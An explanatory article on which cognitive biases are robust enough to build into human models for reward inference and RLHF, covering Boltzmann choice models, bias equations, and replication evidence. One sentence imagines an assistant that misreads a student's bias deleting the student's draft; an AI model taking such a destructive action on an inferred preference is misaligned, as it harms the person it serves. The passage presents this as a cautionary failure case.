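# Which cognitive biases are robust enough to build into models of human choice?

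## What does it mean to build a cognitive bias into a model of a person?

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from some standard of rational judgment or choice. A shopper has a bias if they reliably pay too much after seeing a high "original price", but not if they misread a price tag once. Psychologists and behavioral economists have catalogued these biases since the 1970s. Their work now matters to machine learning because many AI systems learn what people want from what people do.

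Reward inference is the general name for working out what a person wants from their choices, demonstrations or ratings. The wants are represented as a reward function, which gives every outcome a number. When the evidence is demonstrations, robotics researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning. Chatbot developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers from a language model. The developers train a reward model to give the preferred answers higher scores, then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. Value learning is reward inference that aims to capture human values broadly enough to guide a capable AI system. All of these methods need a human model (also called a planner), which is an assumed rule for how a person's wants and beliefs produce behavior. The open question is how much of the psychology of bias that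 rule should include.

### From choices to wants

Reward inference runs a model of choice backwards. The designer starts with a prior, P(r), which says how plausible each candidate reward function r is before any behavior comes in. The human model supplies P(c | r), the probability that someone with reward r would make the choice c. Bayes' rule combines the two into a posterior, the updated plausibility of each reward after the choice:

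P(r | c) ∝ P(c | r) × P(r)

The usual human model is the Boltzmann-rational one, in which the probability of an option rises exponentially with its reward:

P(c | r) = exp(β·r(c)) / Σ exp(β·r(c′))

The sum runs over every option c′ open to the person. The parameter β sets how consistently the person picks better options: at β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows without limit the person always takes the best option. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed how much behavior fits this one formula. A comparison is a choice between two options on display. A demonstration is a choice among all the paths the person could have taken, and switching a robot off is a choice against letting it carry on. With only two options the formula depends on nothing but the difference in reward:

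P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(r(A) − r(B))))

According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026), this is still the standard assumption in RLHF, where designers typically fix one β for all annotators and comparisons.

The predicted probability of a choice can depend heavily on the model of the person. Suppose someone refuses a coin flip that wins $15 or loses $10. The loss aversion coefficient, λ, is the weight on losses relative to gains. If λ = 1, a dollar lost counts the same as a dollar won, and the bet is worth 0.5 × 15 − 0.5 × 10 = +$2.50. If λ = 2, a dollar lost counts double, and the bet is worth 0.5 × 15 − 0.5 × 2 × 10 = −$2.50. At β = 1 per dollar, the probability of refusal is about 0.08 under the first model and 0.92 under the second.

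Now suppose the learner starts with two equally plausible rewards. In one, the person cares only about money, while in the other, they also dislike gambling itself, which lowers the value of any bet to them by $5.

| Human model | Chance of refusing if only money matters | Chance of refusing if gambling is also unpleasant | Posterior for a dislike of gambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
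| λ = 2 | 0.92 | over 0.99 | 0.52 |

With λ = 1, a single refusal is strong evidence that the person dislikes gambling. With λ = 2, it is almost no evidence of that, because loss aversion already explains the refusal. Suppose an assistant acting for this person is offered a free coin flip that pays $8 or nothing. If the assistant has inferred a distaste for gambling, it values the flip at 4 − 5 = −$1 and declines. If it has attributed the refusal to loss aversion, it values the flip at +$4 and accepts, because there is nothing to lose.

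Offering the person that free flip would also be a good way to find out which assistant is right. This test works here because the example allows only two rewards and two values of λ. Mindermann and Armstrong proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behavior alone cannot separate a person's wants from their biases if the human model is unrestricted.

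β can account for random mistakes but not for systematic biases, because with two options and any β above zero, the better option always has a probability above one half. A person with λ = 1 and nothing against gambling might refuse the good bet once through carelessness (at β = 0.1 per dollar, the chance is 0.44). But if the same person refuses it nine times in ten, no value of β fits, and a Boltzmann learner has to conclude that the person would rather not bet. Random errors average out as data accumulate, but the learner treats systematic errors as preferences and includes them in its estimate of the reward.

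*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives a more everyday example. A graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A learner that models human error only as random noise cannot infer whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. If the model includes the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long tasks take, the learner can infer that the student underestimated the work.

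Horter and colleagues limit the damage from biased comparisons without modeling the bias itself. They use a language model to estimate how likely a given comparison is to reflect a bias, and they lower β for the suspect comparisons so that those count for less. A learner that modeled the direction and size of the error could still extract information from the biased answers.

### Four biases as equations

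Building a bias into the human model means replacing the reward r in the exponent with a distorted value V, which a formula with one or two extra parameters computes from r. The model assumes the person chooses according to V, but the learner still infers r. The designer can fix the extra parameters in advance or have the learner estimate them along with the reward. The four main candidates are loss aversion, probability weighting, present bias and anchoring, all of which have compact formulas.

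**Loss aversion** is the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. In its simplest form:

v(x) = x for gains, and v(x) = λ·x for losses

At λ = 2, a person will risk $10 on a coin flip only if the win is at least $20. The equation comes from prospect theory, the account of choice under risk in which people value gains and losses instead of final wealth. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) fitted a slightly more curved version to the choices of 25 people and got a median λ of 2.25. Later work has both supported and disputed that estimate. The formula also needs a reference point, the level above which an outcome is a gain and below which it is a loss, but Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged that they had no formal theory of how people frame outcomes.

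**Probability weighting** is the tendency to treat small chances as larger than they are and large chances as smaller. Tversky and Kahneman used this curve:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

At γ = 1, the weight equals the probability. At γ = 0.61, the median estimate for gains, a 5% chance gets a weight of about 13% and a 95% chance gets about 79%. The raw answers are similar. The median participant valued a 5% chance of $100 at $14 and a 95% chance at $78.

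**Present bias** is a preference that shifts toward the earlier of two moments as that moment gets close. O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later*, illustrate it with a chore that takes seven hours on April 1 or eight hours on April 15. Asked in February, nearly everyone picks the seven hours. When April 1 arrives, most people are apt to put it off. The simplest equation gives everything after the present moment a single extra discount, b:

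V = u₀ + b·(δ·u₁ + δ²·u₂ + …)

Here u₀ is how good the present moment is, the later terms cover future moments, and δ is ordinary patience. (Economists usually write b as β, but it is unrelated to the Boltzmann β.) With δ close to 1, the person puts the chore off whenever 8b is less than 7, which means b is below 0.875. In February, b multiplies both options, so it doesn't affect the choice.

Hyperbolic discounting has the same consequence with a smooth curve, dividing the value of an outcome by its delay d:

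V = u / (1 + k·d)

With k = 1 per day, $100 today is worth more than $110 tomorrow (100 versus 55), but $110 in 31 days is worth more than $100 in 30 days (3.44 versus 3.23). Discounting by a constant percentage per day cannot produce this reversal.

**Anchoring** is the pull of a numerical judgment toward a number the person considered beforehand. Choplin and Tawney (2010), in *Mathematically Modeling Anchoring Effects*, propose a weighted average:

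estimate = w·A + (1 − w)·U

A is the anchor and U is what the person would have said without it. In the classic demonstration, people who first compared the share of African countries in the United Nations with 10% gave a median estimate of 25%, and people who first compared it with 65% gave a median estimate of 45%. If both groups had the same U and put the same weight w on the anchor, then w was about 0.36 and U was about 34%.

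U is the quantity a learner should recover, but nobody can observe it, and asking for it directly creates a new anchor. Choplin and Tawney avoided this by having train passengers in Chicago mark the height of the Sears Tower on a drawing before they saw the anchor, and using a separate group to convert the marks into feet. Their best fit was w = 0.47, for one building and one anchor. A system that learns from everyday ratings or stated prices will rarely have such a drawing, and will often have no record of the anchor the person saw.

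### A preference learner with biases inside

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) was an early demonstration that these equations can be useful inside a learner. A simulated person walks through a small grid of streets with a Vegetarian Cafe, a Noodle Shop and two branches of a donut store, and eats at one of them. The learner is given only the route.

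A model of a person who discounts hyperbolically must also specify what the person expects of their own future choices. A naive discounter assumes that they will later weigh things as they do now, while a sophisticated one foresees the change. Suppose a cafe is worth 10 and lies five steps away, and a donut is worth 6 and lies three steps away on the same road. With k = 1 per step, each value is divided by one plus the number of steps remaining. At the start, the person prefers the cafe, which has a discounted value of 10/6 against 6/4 for the donut. At the door of the donut store, with the cafe still two steps away, they prefer the donut, which is now worth 6 against 3.3 for the cafe. The naive walker therefore sets out for the cafe but ends up with a donut. The sophisticated walker anticipates this and takes a longer road that avoids the store.

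Evans and colleagues also allowed for false beliefs, so a person might walk toward a restaurant without knowing it had closed. The learner then jointly inferred how much the person liked each place, what they believed, whether and how steeply they discounted, whether they were naive or sophisticated, and how noisy their choices were.

The results were often a set of linked possibilities instead of a single answer. The route that heads for the cafe but stops at the donut store implied either very noisy behavior or a naive discounter who prefers the cafe, but not by enough to resist temptation. The detour past a closed Noodle Shop could be explained by either a sophisticated person avoiding donuts or someone who wanted noodles and did not know the shop was shut.

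In the most telling case, the person eats donuts in two episodes and reaches the cafe in a third, by a longer route. A model without time inconsistency infers that the person prefers donuts and has to treat the detour as noise. The model with biases gave a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the cafe. A Boltzmann model of a consistent agent could not infer a preference that goes against most of the person's choices.

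The number is modest, and it depends on the prior, rising as the designer expects less noise beforehand. The check on it was also weak. No real person's preferences were involved, so Evans and colleagues compared the number with the judgments of 50 people who saw the same three episodes. Of these, 54% favored the cafe, with a margin of error of seven points, which is close to an even split. They listed finding a better standard than human judgment as a priority for later work. They showed that a learner whose model of a person includes a bias can reach different, sensible conclusions because of it, but not that those conclusions are true of any real person.

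Modeling the bias correctly may not be enough either. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) showed that when people discount hyperbolically, their behavior is generally consistent with too many reward functions to determine which course of action would be best for them.

*Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to prospect theory, using a robot that moves among pedestrians, where collisions are rare and serious. Simulated users compared robot actions with uncertain outcomes. One learner modeled users as weighing outcomes by their actual probabilities, while the other estimated loss aversion and probability weighting along with the reward. When the simulated users had Tversky and Kahneman's parameters, the learner with biases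 chose clearly better actions. When the users had no bias, the simpler learner did best because the extra parameters only slowed learning. Modeling a bias therefore has a drawback even when nothing in the model is wrong, and it helps only if real people have the bias. The experiment could not test whether they do, because the users were simulated with the same equations that were being tested.

### What "robust" can mean

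Psychologists often call an effect robust, and for a modeler the word covers at least five separate properties.

The most familiar is that the effect replicates: new researchers with new participants find it again. This is far from automatic. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), researchers retested 274 published claims and found a statistically significant result in the original pattern for 151 of them, or 55%. (Students of research methods also have a narrower use of the word. In WesternU's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?*, robustness means testing the same question with alternative analyses of the same data.)

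Even if an effect replicates every time, we may not know how large it is. Effect size expresses a difference on a common scale, usually by dividing the gap between two group averages by the spread among individuals. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis, pools 2,601 effect sizes and reports an overall value of 0.825 on a measure called Hedges' g. If answers follow a bell curve, the average answer from people who saw a high anchor is higher than roughly 80% of the answers from people who saw a low one.

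Heterogeneity and publication bias can both make such an average misleading. Heterogeneity is real variation in an effect between studies or people, beyond sampling error, and it accounts for about 94% of the variation among results in this meta-analysis. Publication bias inflates the average because significant results are more likely to be published. The anchoring literature has a lot of publication bias, though the effect stays large after correction. A modeler also can't use g as the value of w in the equation, because the two are different quantities.

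A third property is that researchers can measure the bias in a single person. This requires reliability, meaning that a test ranks the same people consistently across occasions or across its own items. An effect can replicate well without being reliable in this sense. The Stroop effect, the delay in naming the ink color of a word that spells a different color, shows up in almost any small sample, yet people's scores often correlate poorly from one session to the next. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) named this pattern in *The reliability paradox*. It arises because an experiment detects an average effect most easily when everyone responds alike, and small measurement errors are then enough to reshuffle the ranking. Anchoring seems to have the same problem, as Röseler, Weber and colleagues report in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*. Modelers have much better grounds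 for giving such an effect one parameter value for a population than a separate value for each user.

A parameter that researchers estimate from small laboratory gambles is useful to a learner only if it still holds for choices about pensions or ratings of chatbot answers. Tversky and Kahneman's data give some reason to doubt that parameters carry over, even within one experiment. Their participants were mostly cautious about likely gains and about unlikely losses, as the theory predicts, but those who were unusually cautious about likely gains were hardly more cautious than other participants about unlikely losses. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that there was no general trait of risk aversion.

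Last, and most important for reward inference, getting the bias wrong has to change the inferred reward. A large bias can be harmless. If a person sees the same anchor before rating each product on a list, the anchoring equation moves the ratings closer together but keeps their order, so a learner that uses only the order is unaffected. If the anchors differ, the order can reverse. With w = 0.36, a product worth $20 to the person gets a rating of about $34 after an anchor of $60, while a product worth $25 gets about $20 after an anchor of $10.

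Building the wrong bias into a model can do as much harm as leaving one out. In Shah and colleagues' example of the graduate student, a learner that attributes the missed deadline to hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. An assistant trying to help could then delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

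## How long are the lists of biases, and how much of them replicates?

Anyone looking for biases to put into a model of human choice can start from Wikipedia's list of cognitive biases. It was the longest list that Dimara, Franconeri and colleagues (2018) could find when they compiled *A Task-based Taxonomy of Cognitive Biases for Information Visualization*. They took the November 20, 2017 version, which had 176 entries, and searched for one paper per entry that described an experiment testing the bias on people. They found no such paper for 21 entries, and they counted 13 duplicates. Their final tally was 154, including three biases they added.

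Dimara and colleagues needed only one peer-reviewed paper to include a bias, and they did not examine the paper's design, statistics or effect size. So 154 is roughly the number of biases that researchers have reported seeing in experiments, and many of them may not be real.

The listed biases may not be distinct either. Dimara and colleagues kept two entries separate whenever researchers had published on them under different names, even if the two looked alike. The current Wikipedia list has separate entries for loss aversion, where giving up an object hurts more than acquiring it helps, and the endowment effect, where people demand more to give up an object than they would pay to get it. It also has separate entries for present bias and hyperbolic discounting, and it lists the subadditivity effect twice. A modeler who gave each entry its own parameter would model some tendencies two or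 three times.

Other entries on the list are opposites, such as optimism bias and pessimism bias, or the gambler's fallacy (expecting tails after five heads) and the hot-hand fallacy (expecting a sixth success after five). Both biases in a pair can be real, in different circumstances. But a model of human choice that includes both fallacies without a rule for when each applies can't predict whether someone will bet on heads or tails, because it can explain either bet equally well.

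Dimara and colleagues sorted their 154 biases by experimental task, and only 33 involved choosing between options. Another 33 involved estimating a quantity, and the rest were about recalling things, explaining events, testing hypotheses or giving opinions. An error of memory can still change a choice by changing what the person believes. A typical entry is also just a one-sentence description. The IKEA effect, for example, is the tendency to overvalue furniture one has assembled oneself. A modeler would also need to know how much people overvalue it, and whether the effect grows with the hours of work or fades after a month.

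Finally, psychologists disagree about which entries are errors. Dimara and colleagues mention an experiment in which students compared the populations of cities and did better on foreign cities than on those of their own country, because they could assume that a city they had never heard of was small, which is usually right abroad. The dispute matters for reward inference. For example, people give more to help one identified child than many anonymous ones. The learner should correct for this tendency if it is a bias but keep it if it reflects what donors care about.

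### The short lists that preference learners use

Researchers in reward inference have mostly ignored the long catalogs and worked with a handful of biases. Evans and colleagues used hyperbolic discounting and false beliefs. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues simulated people who were myopic, overconfident, underconfident, or hyperbolic discounters (naive or sophisticated). *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) covers people who misunderstand how their actions affect the world, such as a video game player who is wrong about how the controls work.

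What these biases have in common is that each is a small change to the equation with which a planning algorithm computes the value of a situation s:

V(s) = max over actions a of Σ p(s′ | s, a) · (r(s, a) + δ·V(s′))

The sum is over the possible next situations s′, p is the probability of each, r is the immediate reward, and δ measures ordinary patience.

| Bias | Change to the equation |
|---|---|
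| Myopia | Stop looking ahead after a few steps, or lower δ |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Make the discount depend on the delay |
| Risk sensitivity | Replace r with a curved or loss-averse value, or give bad outcomes extra weight |
| False beliefs about dynamics | Replace p with the probabilities the person believes in |
| Overconfidence | Push p toward certainty |
| Underconfidence | Push p toward even odds |

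Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) say openly in *Human irrationality: both bad and good for reward inference* that they generated their set of biases by altering one part of the equation after another. This is a sensible way to explore how irrationality affects a learner, and it means that existing software can simulate every bias on the list, but it doesn't tell us which biases people have. Psychologists usually use "overconfidence" to mean rating one's own performance higher than it was, but the table uses the word for something else.

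The equation also explains why some biases are missing from the list. Sunk cost is the tendency to stick with something because of money or effort already spent, so it depends on the past, whereas V(s) depends only on the present situation and what can follow from it. Framing depends on how the options are described, and the options in a grid of streets come without descriptions. A modeler can add both biases by expanding s to include the history or the wording, but this makes the problem bigger, and the modeler must decide what to record. Framing and sunk cost have better replication records than several of the biases on the list.

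Developers of language models instead use data from people reading and rating text. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind list the biases they think could affect raters. These are primacy and recency effects (extra weight on whatever comes first or last), egocentric bias, self-enhancement bias, acquiescence bias (a tendency to agree), risk aversion and myopia. Only risk aversion and myopia are also on the planning list, and the paper gives no equation for any of the biases. The researchers warn that the categories are neither distinct nor exhaustive, and that new biases may start to matter as the answers get harder to judge.

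Their discussion of length shows that naming a bias may not be enough to model it. Reward models tend to score longer answers higher. Raters may want informative answers, which are often longer. They may like length itself, or they may fall back on "longer is better" when they are tired or can't follow the content. In the first case, the raters are making no mistake, and the reward model has wrongly learned to favor length itself. In the last, the bias grows with fatigue and difficulty, so a constant bonus per word would not model it correctly.

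Researchers choose biases for testing language models by yet another criterion, which is whether a bias shows up when an experimenter changes the wording of a prompt. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg and colleagues, 2024) covered 30 such biases, and *The Bias Is in the Details* (Knipper and colleagues, 2025) covered eight. This criterion suits tests of chatbots, but it has little to do with whether a bias distorts the choices from which a system infers what people want.

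The best-known attempt to put a bias into the training of language models is KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024. It needs only a rating of good or bad for each answer, instead of comparisons between pairs. The training objective treats an answer as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, as in prospect theory. But the exponent in Tversky and Kahneman's value curve made the objective hard to optimize, so Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the curve with a logistic one of broadly similar shape. They also let developers set the weights on gains and losses, which are equal by default. KTO matched or beat methods that learn from pairs, but this is weak evidence about human loss aversion, because a loss function can train a model well without describing people accurately. In *Humanline* (2025), Ethayarajh and coauthors took the idea further,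 arguing that clipping, which engineers had already added to reinforcement learning to keep it stable, resembles the way people distort probabilities.

### The mass replications

The Many Labs project, which Klein, Ratliff and colleagues describe in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, was the first large test of several classic biases at once. Teams in several countries tested the same 13 effects on 36 samples totaling 6,344 people, with 27 samples in laboratories and nine online. Ten effects replicated consistently. One, in which imagining contact with an outgroup reduces prejudice, got weak support. The two that failed were both priming effects, in which a glimpse of a flag or of money was supposed to shift people's political views.

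Four of the ten successful replications are of well-known biases: anchoring, sunk cost, gain-loss framing and a version of the gambler's fallacy. In the sunk cost study, participants imagined having a ticket to an important football game on a freezing day, and rated from 1 to 9 how likely they were to go. Those told they had paid for the ticket gave higher ratings than those told it was free. The original study had found only a marginal difference. In the gambler's fallacy study, participants imagined walking in on a man rolling three dice. Those who imagined seeing three sixes guessed that he had been rolling for longer than those who imagined seeing two sixes and a three.

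Klein and colleagues chose studies that were short, worked in a web browser and (with one exception) compared just two conditions. Some of the effects already had a strong record. Because the thirteen effects were not a random sample, the fact that ten replicated can't be used to estimate how much of a 154-entry catalog would replicate.

A second round, Many Labs 2, was larger and had weaker results. It covered 28 findings, with 15,305 participants from 36 countries and territories, and 15 of the findings (54%) replicated at the usual level of significance. The median effect size fell from 0.60 in the original studies to 0.15. A comparison in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model* includes a typical failure, the finding that reading that nature is orderly makes people more willing to pursue their goals. The original estimate was d = 0.49, with a confidence interval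 from almost zero to 0.97, which was wide enough to cast doubt on the finding even before the replication. The replication estimate was −0.02, give or take 0.05.

The 2026 project that retested 274 claims from across the social and behavioral sciences had nearly the same success rate, 55%. So about even odds of replication seems a fair starting estimate for a published finding that nobody has yet repeated. The famous problems about risk and judgment have replicated more often.

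Prospect theory has the best record. Kahneman and Tversky based their 1979 case for it on 20 choices between two options, arranged in 13 contrasts. In a typical contrast, most people preferred a certain 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000. When both probabilities were divided by four, most preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. Someone who maximizes expected utility cannot have both preferences, because dividing both probabilities by four doesn't change which option has the higher expected utility. Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020) repeated the whole study in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, with 4,098 participants in 19 countries and 13 languages. They changed only the currencies and amounts, and had every participant answer every question. They concluded that the theory's empirical foundations "replicate beyond any reasonable thresholds."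 The results replicated for 94% of the items and 12 of the 13 contrasts, though some effects were weaker than in 1979.

That seems right for these qualitative patterns, but it doesn't support every number that economists have since attached to the theory, including the loss aversion coefficient.

Gilad Feldman's group at the University of Hong Kong has rerun classic studies of judgment one at a time. Many of these replications are Registered Reports, for which reviewers accept the plan before anyone collects data, so null results get published too. *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms* is about mental accounting, the habit of treating money differently depending on which imaginary budget it belongs to. It includes three problems that Tversky and Kahneman devised in the 1980s.

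In the first problem, some people imagine being $300 richer and choose between a sure gain of $100 and an even chance of gaining $200 or nothing. Others imagine being $500 richer and choose between a sure loss of $100 and an even chance of losing $200 or nothing. Both groups face the same final amounts. In the second problem, people say whether they would travel 20 minutes to save $5 on an item costing either $15 or $125. In the third, they say whether they would buy a theater ticket after losing either a $10 bill or a ticket they had already bought for $10.

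| Problem | Original result | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Take the sure option: gains vs. losses | 72% vs. 36% | 84% vs. 56% |
| Travel to save $5: on $15 vs. on $125 | 68% vs. 29% | 11% vs. 7% |
| Buy a ticket: after losing cash vs. a ticket | 88% vs. 46% | 90% vs. 77% |

The researchers counted the first and third as successes and the second as a failure, but these verdicts leave out details that matter for modeling. In the first problem the gap remained, but most people now took the sure loss, whereas most originally gambled to avoid a loss. In the third, the gap shrank from 42 percentage points to 13. The second may have failed because $5 is no longer enough to get anyone to travel for 20 minutes, whatever the price of the item. Many Labs 2 used a version of the question with updated prices and did find the effect, though it was smaller than in the original.

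Many well-known results still haven't had such a test. Dilip Soman reported in 2001 that sunk costs of time influence people less than sunk costs of money. *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*, a replication from the same group, notes that Soman's article had 680 citations by November 2023 and, as far as the team knew, no direct replication. Whether the effect holds would matter to a system that learns from how people spend their working hours.

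### Some biases hold up better than others

The framing effect is among the most reliable in the field. In the standard test, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. One program will save 200 for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Most people choose the certain option, but more people gamble when the same programs are described by the number who will die. Many Labs put the effect at d = 0.60, and *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic* found 0.69. The difference is small but statistically clear, and it held in a comparison of Americans only. So the size of the effect depends somewhat on what is going on in the world.

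The conjunction fallacy is just as easy to reproduce, but its size depends much more on the question. Participants read about Linda, who is outspoken and concerned with social justice, and most then rank "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller". This ranking must be wrong, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Fiedler (1988) found that far fewer participants made the error when asked how many of 100 women like Linda fit each description. Critics took this to mean that the fallacy was largely an artifact of the word "probable". Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021), also in Feldman's group, took a position in between in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias, when it occurs*. A modeler can be confident that the fallacy exists without knowing how often it will affect a given person's beliefs outside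 the laboratory.

Ease of retrieval has a weaker record. People asked to recall twelve times they were assertive rate themselves as less assertive than people asked to recall six, supposedly because coming up with twelve is hard. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2018) pooled 263 studies in *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?* and found a medium-sized average effect. Correcting for publication bias cut it by up to a third. The feeling of ease accounted for only a third to a half of the effect, so it's unclear what mechanism to model even if the average is right.

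Present bias is the most awkward case because preference learners have relied on it so heavily. In the equation for it, b = 1 means no bias. Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021) pooled 220 estimates from experiments, mostly using money, in which people divide a budget between an earlier and a later date. The average b was between 0.95 and 0.97, which is a small bias. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2021) included other methods in *Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias* and got 0.82 for money, or 0.87 after correcting for publication bias.

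The model's predictions can depend on whether b is 0.96 or 0.87. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's chore example, a person procrastinates if b is below 0.875. The average person would therefore procrastinate according to the meta-analysis that estimates b at 0.87, just below the threshold, but not according to the one that estimates it at 0.96.

Both numbers may be wrong for chores, though. People don't have to spend money the day it arrives, so the date of a payment is a poor guide to when they enjoy it. In *Working over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015) ran both kinds of experiment and estimated b at about 0.97 for money and 0.89 for tedious work. This supports the idea that present bias is real but applies more to experiences than to payments. If so, a designer who fits b to choices between payments will get a value that is accurate for payments but not for experiences such as chores.

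The largest argument over how much of this research survives correction is about nudges. A nudge changes how options are presented without changing the options themselves, for instance by making one of them the default, and many nudges are supposed to work by exploiting a bias. Mertens and colleagues (2022), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, combined 447 effect sizes from over two million participants and reported an average of d = 0.43. Maier and colleagues replied the same year with *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. Publication bias means that most small studies go unpublished unless they happen to find large effects. Statistical models of this selection can estimate what the average would be without it, and by averaging over several of them, Maier and colleagues got d = 0.04, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14.

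Such corrections are unreliable when the true effects differ a lot, as they do between a pension default and a calorie label, and Maier and colleagues accepted that some nudges might work. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) avoids the problem of selective publication by using all 126 trials that two American "nudge units" had run, published or not, on 23 million people. The average nudge raised take-up by 1.4 percentage points, against 8.7 points in comparable academic publications. An effect of 1.4 points is real and often worth having, but the estimate of 0.43 now looks much too high. A modeler who took the strength of a bias from the published nudge literature would probably have overestimated it too.

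### Why a replication doesn't supply a parameter

Suppose a modeler uses only framing, the most secure effect, and wants to estimate parameter values from the disease problem. The pandemic study is unusually convenient for this because its result, before conversion to d, was in log odds. The frame shifted the log odds of choosing the safe program by 1.24, which would raise the share choosing it from 35% to 65%. In a Boltzmann-rational model, the log odds of choosing A over B are β times the difference in value, so the modeler can use 1.24 directly as the change in that product.

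Now add prospect theory's value curve, in which x lives saved are worth x^α and x lives lost are worth −λ·x^α. With 600 lives as the unit and probabilities taken at face value, the shift between frames is:

β · [((1/3)^α − 1/3) + λ·((2/3)^α − 2/3)]

If α = 1, both parts are zero whatever λ is. Loss aversion in its simplest form doesn't produce this framing effect at all, and the work is done by the curvature α. For any α below 1, many combinations give exactly 1.24:

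| α | λ | β needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 1 | 15.5 |
| 0.88 | 2.25 | 10.2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 2.1 |

The replication fits all four rows equally well. But if the same α and λ applied to money, a person would probably accept the coin flip to win $15 or lose $10 at λ = 1 and refuse it at λ = 2.25. Using the choice rates in the two frames separately gives two equations instead of one, but there are three unknowns, and probability weighting would add a fourth.

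The contrasts that Ruggeri and colleagues replicated have the same limitation. The preference for a certain 3,000, together with the reversal at lower odds, rules out γ = 1 in the probability weighting curve. But γ = 0.61 and γ = 0.8 both produce this pattern, even if utility is linear in money. A 5% chance gets a weight of 13% under the first value and about 9% under the second. Replicating the pattern is evidence against expected utility theory, but it barely helps in choosing between the two values.

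The football ticket study provides no equation to fit, because participants had either paid or not. It can't show whether a $200 ticket has a stronger effect than a $20 one. The effect size also depends partly on the questionnaire. The same one-point difference between groups is d = 0.33 if the answers have a standard deviation of three points and d = 0.5 if it is two. On a scale that stops at 9, keen fans who are already near the top can't go much higher, which shrinks both the difference and the standard deviation. *Under my umbrella*, a study of how rating scales obscure effect sizes, lists the Many Labs sunk cost data among the cases possibly affected.

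Estimating a parameter takes many choices from each person, with stakes and probabilities that vary enough to separate one explanation from another. Tversky and Kahneman did this in 1992 with 25 people. The mass replications have thousands of participants, but their organizers generally chose quick studies with two conditions, which are poorly suited to estimating parameters.

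## Does anchoring hold up, and in which form?

In 1995, Jacowitz and Kahneman set the pattern for most anchoring experiments when they asked 156 students at Berkeley to estimate 15 quantities, such as the length of the Mississippi River. Some students only gave estimates. Others first said whether the quantity was more or less than a given number, called an anchor, which was either low or high. For the Mississippi, the anchors were 70 and 2,000 miles. The median estimate of its length was 800 miles without an anchor, 300 after the low one and 1,500 after the high one.

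In Choplin and Tawney's weighted-average formula, the weight on the anchor, w, equals the gap between the two groups' estimates divided by the gap between their anchors. For the river question, w is 1,200/1,930, or about 0.62, compared with 0.36 for the question about African countries. The high anchor also made people's estimates more accurate, since the river is about 2,320 miles long.

Klein and colleagues included four of the 15 questions in the Many Labs project, and anchoring was one of the few effects with a larger effect size than in the original study. But the anchors didn't necessarily have more influence, since the raw estimates after low and high anchors, reported in the LessWrong forum post *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias?*, were closer together in the replication. In the original study, people estimated the height of Mount Everest at about 8,000 feet after an anchor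 of 2,000 feet, and at 42,550 feet after an anchor of 45,500. In the replication, the estimates were 11,800 and 34,500 feet. With the same anchors, w falls from roughly 0.79 to 0.52. The effect size may have increased because the answers were less spread out, or because the two teams calculated it differently.

Klein and colleagues also replaced the comparison question with a true statement, such as "Everest is taller than 2,000 feet." People who use that statement in their estimate aren't necessarily making a mistake. Even a question can work as a hint, because people expect the number in it to be near the answer. If a buyer can infer something about quality from an asking price, a learner that corrects for anchoring by removing the price's influence also removes some of what the buyer knows.

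### What the average hides

Schley and Weingarten's *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* covers 2,601 effect sizes, of which 1,280 compare high anchors with low ones. It reports an average of 0.825, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.765 to 0.884. The interval for the average is narrow, but the results of individual studies vary far more.

The usual measure of heterogeneity is I². If τ is the standard deviation of the true effects and σ is the typical sampling error:

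I² = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

At the reported I² of 93.7%, τ is about 3.9 times σ. Calculating τ, the spread of true effects, therefore requires σ, which depends on how many people took part. If a typical comparison had 50 people in each group, σ would be about 0.21 and τ about 0.8. Assuming the true effects are normally distributed, 95% of them would then lie between −0.75 and 2.4, and about one in seven would be negative. With 200 people in each group, the same I² gives a τ of 0.4 and a range from 0.04 to 1.6. In either case, the average effect of 0.825 is a poor prediction for any one new setting.

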